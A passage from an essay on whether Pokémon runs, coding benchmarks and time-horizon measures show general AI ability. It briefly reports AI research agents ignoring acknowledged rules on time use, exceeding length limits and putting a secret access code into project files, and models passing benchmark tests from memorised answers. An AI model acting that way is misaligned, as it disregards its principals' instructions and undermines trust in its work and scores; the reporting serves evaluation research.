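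The researchers describe each system by how it represents the game, which tools it has, how it stores memories, what feedback it gets and whether the model was trained for the task. They also built their own harness and ran five leading models in it. The harness has a pathfinder, a way to look up knowledge, and helper agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether the model has met its objectives.

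| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning entry, a network trained for the route | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied on a language model and harness alone | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |
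| Leading models without a harness | Almost no progress |

Since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same harness, the large gap between them must come from the models, including how quickly each one responds. But without a harness, all the models looked equally bad at the game. They wandered about, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. It therefore makes little sense to split credit for a finish by percentage between the model and the harness, because a harness can be essential even when one model does much better with it than another.

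Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, although the model and harness were the same. Nearly every full-game result in the first table comes from a single run. If full-game times vary as much, a model may finish in half the time of another by luck.

A general-purpose harness was not enough either. Karten and colleagues tried Claude Code and the equivalent coding tools from OpenAI and Google, and found that models running in them lost track of their progress. These harnesses work well for coding, where a task usually fits into one session.

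The winning entry was also evidence of how much developers can contribute. A language model split the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The entry's developers then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The entry beat the average human by a wide margin, but like the small network that finished Red in 2025, it succeeded because it had been trained on the game it was playing.

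### Where Opus 4.5 got stuck

Successive models on the Claude stream can also be compared, because they played the same game with roughly similar amounts of help. The stream shows in detail what went wrong. For example, Opus 4.5 spent about 162,000 of its 230,000 steps in two buildings.

One was Silph Co., an office block with many floors. To get any further, the player needs a card key on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 had somehow come to treat items on the ground as worthless. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character, even though the harness had labelled it. It searched the same floors for weeks, then picked up the key on one trip for no obvious reason. By then it had taken more than 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 in the whole game before it.

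Poor vision explains only part of this, because the label was available as text. The model searched based on a false assumption and did not explore in a way that would have exposed the mistake. A child who picks up everything within reach would have found the key without knowing what it was for.

The other building was the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open and close barriers. A player has to notice what changes after pressing each switch. Opus 4.5 could not keep track of these changes, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes, where they continued to mislead it. The mansion took 112,000 steps. Viewers thought the model found the last key by chance.

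Between these two disasters, Opus 4.5 got through the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps, though people had expected the area to be very hard for it. It searched methodically and kept good notes. It missed an item it later needed to trade for the ability to push boulders, but when it realised this, it used its notes to go straight back. The notes let it repeat anything it had understood and recorded correctly, but they didn't help it correct a misunderstanding.

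A few obstacles account for most of the steps, so a small improvement in a model can greatly reduce its total, and comparing totals can exaggerate how much better the model is. Opus 4.5 needed roughly 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, nearly seven times as many as Opus 4.6, which needed about 30,000. But a friend of Julian Bradshaw's, who had not followed Opus 4.6 very closely, thought the two runs were broadly similar, with a few notable improvements.

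The same applies to the difference between getting stuck and finishing. Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches in Victory Road without the new zoom tool. It was also lucky that it had earlier thrown away the item that teaches Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Previous Claude models tended to use Dig when they got confused, which reset the boulder puzzles. One viewer doubted that Dig would have ruined the run, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the solutions and re-solved several puzzles quickly. Either way, the finish fits the gradual improvement described earlier.

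### Screenshots and a notebook

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed with what it called "a minimal, vision-only harness". The model received raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. If the description is accurate, this run answers much of the complaint that success comes from the harness rather than the model. The evidence, however, is Anthropic's account of its own product. The company published a time-lapse video, but Hu found no step count, cost, code or number of attempts.

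Hu, a Pokémon fan who had already built a simple harness, tried to replicate the result. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, then pressed buttons or rewrote the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness prompted the model for a summary and deleted the rest of the history. The game did not pause while the model was thinking. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, so the model also had to read low-resolution Chinese characters.

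Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. When Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, the model had three Pokémon and was on its way to Mt. Moon. The best earlier result Hu found under similar conditions was completing less than 1% of Pokémon Crystal. The run is good evidence that Fable 5 can play from screenshots, but it covers only the start of the game.

Opus 4.5 won every badge and still got stuck, so Hu goes too far in concluding that finishing the game at this pace would depend on budget rather than ability. The budget is also uncertain. In a later post, Hu estimates that 2,000 turns covered about a tenth of the main story, which would put a full game at around 20,000 turns and $735. But the game's clock advanced only 19 minutes during those turns. If a full game takes 25 hours on that clock, the same pace implies about 158,000 turns and $5,800.

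A run in August allows a rough comparison with Karten and colleagues' test. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu (2026) had the same model play Sapphire, which shares its setting and first gym leader with Emerald. Fable 5 beat Roxanne after about 1,110 turns. If its speed was constant, that took about four hours, roughly three times the human average in Emerald. The games are not identical, and Fable 5 had notes and summaries that an unaided model would lack. Still, leading models in 2025 had apparently needed a much more elaborate harness to make any progress on almost the same route.

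Even in a simple harness, the wording of the instructions can matter. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu compared two FireRed runs by Kimi K3, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the first, the instructions listed what to record and told the model to update its notes whenever something important changed. K3 rewrote its notes 160 times. In one rewrite it left out that it had already delivered a parcel, and it then spent about 470 turns trying to redo the errand.

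Hu then replaced the list with a warning that the model would forget anything it left out. In the next run, K3 rewrote its notes only 69 times, made them about three times as long and did not repeat the errand. But it decided that some trees were steps it could climb, and wrote in its notes not to reconsider this. There was only one run with each set of instructions, and K3 started each with a different Pokémon, so the new wording may not explain the whole difference.

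How much a notebook helps also depends on the model's skill at using it, so part of the help that seems to come from the harness is due to the model. According to a post by Anthropic that Hu describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files after 14,000 steps and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten well-organised files and three badges. Anthropic also says that in Slay the Spire, a card game, file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

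### What the model already knew

The result looked less straightforward when Hu read the logs of the FireRed run. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote that its rival was about to choose Charmander and start a battle, and that it would then go to Viridian City to collect Oak's Parcel. Nothing on the screen had mentioned the parcel, which a shop clerk only handed over at turn 219. The model also recognised a minor opponent from his first line of dialogue and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. The game was in Chinese, but the model used the English names of towns and characters in its notes.

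Hu had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Hu argues that no instruction could fully prevent this, because a player has to use prior knowledge even to recognise a health bar. Fable 5 checked its predictions against the screen before acting on them. But it did not have to work out where the story was going, and having to do so is a large part of what makes a long game a test of planning.

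Karten and colleagues are less worried about memorised knowledge, arguing that turning facts about Pokémon into thousands of sensible decisions is very different from recalling the answer to an exam question. The earlier Claude runs support this argument. Engadget reported that Anthropic had not trained Claude to play Red, but that Claude knew the gym leaders' names and their order. This knowledge did not get Claude 3.7 Sonnet very far. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, the model took 78 hours to leave Mt. Moon on its second attempt and later failed because it never worked out that it needed to talk to a character called Bill.

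Memorised knowledge is therefore not enough to finish the game, but it may be much more useful once a model can see well enough to apply it. Fable 5 seems to have used a remembered plan for the overall route and its vision for the individual steps. The Sapphire run followed the same pattern. Before the model fought Roxanne, its notes listed the errands that come after the fight. Karten and colleagues call Emerald unfamiliar territory for language models, but this model seems to have memorised at least the plot.

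To see what happened when the model remembered less, Hu also had it play Crystal in the same harness. Over 763 turns, Fable 5 made three attempts from the start and never got past Route 29, a path near the beginning of the game. It correctly worked out that players can jump down ledges but not climb them, looked for gaps, and recorded where it had failed. Hu thinks it did worse than in FireRed because it knew Crystal's general plot but not its maps.

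That is plausible but far from certain. Crystal was made for an older console with a smaller and cruder picture, so it may have been harder to see. GPT-5.1 had finished Crystal with a minimap, which suggests that a model can cope with the game if something else keeps track of where it has been. Hu's test cannot show whether the model's memory failed or it didn't spot the way through.

K3's first FireRed run avoids that problem, because the game was the same as Fable 5's. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu reports that after 2,000 turns K3 had no badge and had got only as far as Fable 5 had after about 700. K3 knew about the parcel in advance but not whether the laboratory was to the north or the south. Hu attributes its slow progress largely to this weaker memory of the maps. But K3 may also have been worse at seeing or reasoning, and the comparison cannot separate these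 explanations.

### A game without a walkthrough

After these runs, Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, tried Fable 5 on a fan-made Pokémon game, released in January 2026, that it could hardly have memorised. The player joins Team Rocket, the criminal gang. The game reuses some places from FireRed but has its own story and quests. Fable 5 again had 2,000 turns.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket game |
|---|---|---|
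| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Time the model took | 6 hours 45 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times it wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Mentions of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

By these estimates, Fable 5 took a little over twice as long as a person on FireRed and about 9 to 13 times as long on the unfamiliar game. The proportion of repeated screens hardly changed, so it had not simply given up or gone round in circles. It learned to catch Pokémon, lost to another recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch and won it.

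The model's sense of place was much worse. At turn 456, it walked past a building that it described as looking like a Pokémon Center. At turn 1,570, a character sent it on a quest to the Pokémon Center on that island. It went back to the gang's base instead, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the Center might be. Hu concludes that the model's main weakness is turning pictures into a mental map. In a test by Karten and colleagues, language models also had trouble working out where they were and how far they had to go.

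As Hu admits, the comparison still has a serious flaw, because the Team Rocket game begins in a difficult maze, which might have slowed even a model that knew the game well. Hu had also reworded the harness's instructions between the two runs. The new instructions are unlikely to explain the drop, because the Sapphire run used them and got further than the FireRed run. But with one run of each game, the threefold difference in progress only roughly indicates how much a memorised walkthrough helps.

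The result also doesn't show how Fable 5 came to know FireRed so well. Hu raises the possibility that Anthropic trained it specially on Pokémon, since the company's own stream had made the game a showcase, but has no evidence of this. The knowledge could also have come from the many guides to the game on the internet. Hu suggests giving models from several companies the same quiz on obscure details of the game. If they all did equally well, special training by one company would be an unlikely explanation.

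### What a finished run can establish

Whether help from a harness should count depends on the claim being made. One commenter who followed the Claude stream argued that nobody will use these models alone, so it makes more sense to test them with the best software available. Another replied that people take law exams and driving tests with very little help, even if they will later work in teams. The first argument is strong for a buyer choosing a product. For a claim about general intelligence, it matters whether the same help would be useful on other tasks. A notebook would be, since it helps with almost any long task, but a tool that only helps with boulder puzzles would not.

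Fable 5's finish matters most to people who thought a generally intelligent system must be able to finish Pokémon. They could discount the GPT and Gemini runs because of the harnesses, and point out that Claude kept failing with less help. If Anthropic's account is right, a model has now finished a version of the game from the screen alone, and that objection no longer applies. The comparison with children is still open, because it was also about how easily children play, and Anthropic has not said how long the run took.

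Finishing the game is much weaker as a sufficient indicator. Tom's Hardware reports that Jev, with all its coaching, finished Red in under a week. A finish alone doesn't show whether a model had that kind of help or played by itself, so any claim based on it needs a description of the harness and preferably a log that outsiders can read.

Progress through particular obstacles is a better way to compare models than whether they finish the game, provided that the harness stays the same and each model plays several times. Hu plans to go further and use a version of FireRed with a rearranged map. The graphics and rules would be familiar, but Viridian City would no longer be to the north. A model's memory of the original map would be a handicap until the model detected the mistake and made a new map, which finishing the original game does not require.

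## Does solving coding tasks measure more than coding?

A coding benchmark avoids some of the problems with a Pokémon run, because it has hundreds of separate tasks and a program marks them all in the same way. But a high score is evidence of general ability only if the score reflects skill at coding, that skill is enough for a programmer's actual job, and ability at the job carries over to other work. For people who care about coding because it could speed up AI research, the last condition is instead that skill at writing code carries over to doing research.

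### From a score to coding skill

In a SWE-bench task, the model gets an issue and the old code, and its fix counts if it passes hidden tests. Those tests come from the human programmer's fix. They were designed to check that particular change, so they may reject other changes that would also solve the problem.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out unfair tasks. For its 2026 audit, it took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In a task from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue description doesn't include, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues that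 the human fix addressed together, but the model is given a description of only one.

OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, where flaws were most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. If all 82 are practically impossible to pass fairly, a model cannot fairly score much more than 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 80.9%.

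A model can pass a flawed test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a new setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for knowledge of the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 produced the human fix, including the exact condition that ends the routine early. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix from its identification code alone.

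OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of those tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

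Some of the broken tasks have tests that reject correct fixes, while others have tests loose enough to pass incomplete ones, so the errors can lower or raise scores. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Loose tests could explain most of those passes, since they were the fault engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. For the other passes, the model would have had to guess an unstated requirement correctly or rely on memory.

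OpenAI sells coding models, so it has some interest in blaming their remaining failures on the tests. But it also reported that its own model had memorised answers, which makes the audits more credible.

Newer tests are designed to make memory less useful. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 22 substantial programs from scratch in MoonBit, a programming language so new that models have seen little of it. An agent might have to write a program that reads web pages or compressed files, using the published standard for that format. The researchers estimate that each program would take an experienced developer weeks or months. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22, Opus 4.6 completed 15 and Opus 4.5 completed 10. Success rates were lower on the harder programs.

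The agents had some advantages. They could resubmit until the hidden tests passed, and they had probably read similar programs in other languages. But they could not have reproduced these programs in MoonBit from memory. The best models can clearly code, and the audits mainly cast doubt on small differences between high scores.

### From passing tests to finished software

To be accepted, a fix has to pass the tests, and the project's maintainers also have to be willing to add the code and look after it for years. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

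The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could fairly be expected to reach, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average, and they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

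METR's study shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean a model can handle 60% of the issues in a real project. METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

The maintainers' reviews are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. If flawed tests often rejected valid fixes, the maintainers should have found more. The samples may explain the difference, since OpenAI picked the most troublesome tasks and METR covered three of the 12 projects. The standards also differ, because a fix can meet every requirement in an issue and still not satisfy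 a maintainer.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the everyday use of AI coding tools among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main code. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

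Other changes at the company over the same months may have caused some of that increase. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% came at once, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet started gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level.

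The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. According to He and colleagues, their checks are evidence against deliberate gaming of the target but do not show how valuable the added code was. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged experiments, so other firms may gain less.

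In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied stages of the work closer to the customer. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

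| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. New apps became more common in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

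Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. Software needs both code and human work such as reviewing, and extra code is of little use without more of that work. They express this with a standard economic formula in which a number called the elasticity of substitution says how easily one input can replace another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen here only for illustration, the formula becomes

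output = [½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code could not raise it by more than 26%, unless the human work increased too.

This pattern suggests that the tools had not taken over all of a software engineer's job, since that would have removed the bottlenecks too. But it is not clear evidence that agents can't do the remaining work, because a company may insist on human approval for a change that an agent could have checked well. Customers also need time to discover new apps. Releases are a rough measure because they don't measure quality, and the data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

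### METR's time horizon

Time horizons are based on software tasks, but they are sometimes quoted as if they measured how long an AI can do any kind of work. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express benchmark scores in human terms. They collected 170 tasks of very different lengths. One asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds. Another asks for a program that tests financial trades to be made much faster and takes about eight hours.

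The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so the time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

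OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper. The task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than their time horizons. If o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, then β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. The curve then gives o3 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

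An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

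Kwa and colleagues chose tasks meant to capture the skills needed for research and software engineering. They were interested partly in safety, because a system with those skills might be able to carry out dangerous projects by itself. Software tasks also suited their method because a program could score every task, and the instructions could be complete enough for a person who had never seen the code.

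The features that make coding tasks convenient for testing also make them unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. When METR tested its own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a new employee two hours but may take an experienced one only a few minutes.

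The measure is also imprecise for strong models. In January 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under 2 hours to over 20. METR has warned since May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons also vary widely outside software, so a coding figure cannot represent all kinds of work.

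### Why code may be a special case

Models might be better at coding than at other work simply because code is easier to train on. Demirer and colleagues attribute language models' early success in software partly to the regular structure of code and the large amount of it available for training. Automatic tests also help, because in reinforcement learning a model can attempt a programming task many times and receive a reward whenever the tests pass, much as the small Pokémon networks got points for reaching new places. By contrast, a lawyer may not find out for years whether a contract was well written, and nobody can score contracts thousands of times a day to train a model.

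Any task a program can grade can also be a training task, according to METR (2026), a post by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors. AI companies train heavily on such tasks, so a benchmark will tend to overestimate performance in real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026), in *Fortune*, reports a similar argument from Nolan's colleague Jeremy Kahn, who thinks automatic testing made coding easier to automate than other office work will be.

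Training on code could teach habits that are useful elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and the later o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. A Pokémon player who keeps walking into a wall also needs to learn to stop repeating failed actions. However, giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. All these runs were on METR's own tasks, so they don't show whether either habit carries over to different work.

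### Research that starts with code

AI research is a good place to test whether coding skill carries over to other work, because it involves a lot of programming but also requires other skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. The original papers' authors graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

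For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

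The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, but found the later choices poor. The agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. In the personalities project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when they failed, argued that no such signal would work, which one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

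The agents also submitted their drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This resembles Opus 4.5's weeks in Silph Co., where the model kept searching without questioning the assumption that made the search fail. The resemblance is only suggestive, but in both cases the models carried out individual steps competently without changing to a better plan.

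Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. When one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, the agent failed in much the same ways, although it spent its whole budget in about two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what the model can do in advanced AI research.

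Failing to write a NeurIPS paper is weak evidence about general intelligence, since most people could not write one either. In each run, the agents had the technical skill for the research but lacked much of the judgement it required. This contrast is more informative because it shows that an agent can be skilled at the engineering without having that judgement.

### From writing code to better AI

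The instrumental route depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems that write code help to build better ones. The first stage of this loop seems to have begun, judging by the companies' own statements. Anthropic told *Fortune* that AI generates 70–90% of Anthropic's code (Nolan, February 2026). The head of Claude Code said that AI generates about 90% of that product's code. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

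In July, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and risks does not mention this. The companies made all of these measurements themselves, and they profit when people believe them. More importantly, the share of code an AI writes does not measure its share of the research, because a researcher whose AI writes every line may still spend most of the week deciding which experiment to run and what its result means.

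Suppose coding takes half of a research project's time. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If a better AI then makes the coding 100 times as fast as it was originally, research goes only about 1.98 times as fast. The overall speed can never reach twice the original, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before, so a feedback loop that improves only coding soon adds little further speed.

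Cunningham and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities in an Elasticity Institute report on the economics of self-improving AI. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the report discusses what would follow if AI accelerated only the narrow ones and calls for better data on where AI falls short of human researchers. The two rejected papers provide a little of this data and suggest that choosing a direction is still a bottleneck.

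However, agents have beaten expert human results at several research tasks with a clear numerical target, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. Much of the progress at AI companies may come from improvements of this kind. If so, agents could speed up that progress considerably without being able to write an original paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter most. Coding would then be a reasonable guide to how fast AI improves, though still a poor one to what else a model can do.

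### The reply that coding agents already do office work

Some people think this step-by-step caution is out of date because coding agents have already moved beyond code. Anthropic sells Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code that manages files and is meant for people who don't program. According to Nolan, the company built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Matt Shumer, head of the AI company OthersideAI, argued in a widely read essay that what had happened to programmers would soon happen to other workers. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Shumer had given no data for his claim that the models could write complex programs without errors.

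The GDPval results described earlier are better evidence than a new product, which shows what a company hopes to sell, or a founder's impressions, which are hard to check. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as human professionals in most of the comparisons. GDPval measures office tasks directly, so the result is hard to explain if the models are good only at code.

The research runs also offer some support. Much of what the agents did in those six days was ordinary office work. They read and summarised long documents, sent drafts out for comment, collected the replies by email and kept a log of their work. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent running Opus 4.6 built and published an iPhone app.

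But the agents were also unreliable in ways that an employer would notice. Both papers exceeded explicit length limits, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. The agents acknowledged the rules about how to spend their time and later ignored them. One put a secret access code into its project files. A person who wrote such good programs would probably have remembered the page limit, which is one reason an employer can learn more from a coding test about a person than about a model.

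Evidence that coding agents are good general office workers would have to come from their performance on office work. A coding score could still help predict that performance if someone had first checked that models with higher scores also do better at accounts, contracts and correspondence.

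## Do different abilities rise together?

A coding score can indicate a model's other abilities only if they tend to rise with coding ability. Psychologists found such a pattern in people more than a century ago, and several research groups have now looked for it in language models. Most of them find that models that score high on one benchmark also score high on others. They disagree about the cause, which matters because only some causes would make a coding score a good guide to a new model's other abilities.

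### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quality, general intelligence or g, contributed to performance on all the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the later evidence. One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests, and it predicts how well they do at school and at work. When researchers used quite different sets of tests, the general factors they found correlated above 0.95, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

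Psychologists still disagree about what the general factor is. It could be a real capacity, such as how fast the brain processes information. But Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. The factor would then be a useful summary of people's scores but not their cause.

### Extracting a factor from test scores

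The simplest way to find a general factor is principal component analysis. Researchers rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, is 1. They then find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. The sum with the largest variance is the first factor, and dividing its variance by the total variance of the tests gives the share of the variance it explains.

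Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. They are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the weighted sum is

⅓ × (3 + 6 × 0.7) = 2.4

The 3 is the total variance of the tests, and the 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice. The first factor therefore accounts for 2.4 ÷ 3, or 80%, of the total variance.

If we add a fourth test that is uncorrelated with the other three, its weight is zero, because any other weight would lower the variance of the sum. That variance is still 2.4, but the total variance of the tests is now 4, so the factor's share falls to 60%. This would still be a strong general factor by human standards, but a person's score on the factor would not help predict their score on the fourth test.

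| Tests | Share carried by the first factor | Factor's correlation with the fourth test |
|---|---|---|
| Three, all correlating at 0.7 | 80% | — |
| The same three and one unrelated test | 60% | 0 |
| Four, all correlating at 0.47 | 60% | 0.77 |

The last two rows have the same share, even though the factor predicts the fourth test fairly well in one and not at all in the other. If three of the tests are exams and the fourth is Pokémon, a large general factor doesn't show that exam scores predict progress in the game, so someone has to check that correlation directly.

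### Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for a general factor in the public test results of 591 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.45–0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

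With the simple method above, 12 tests that all correlated at 0.73 would give a share of about 75%. Ilić and Gignac's figure is lower because they used a stricter form of factor analysis, which leaves out variance found in only one test or shared only by the knowledge and reading tests. Percentages from studies that use different methods therefore can't be compared directly.

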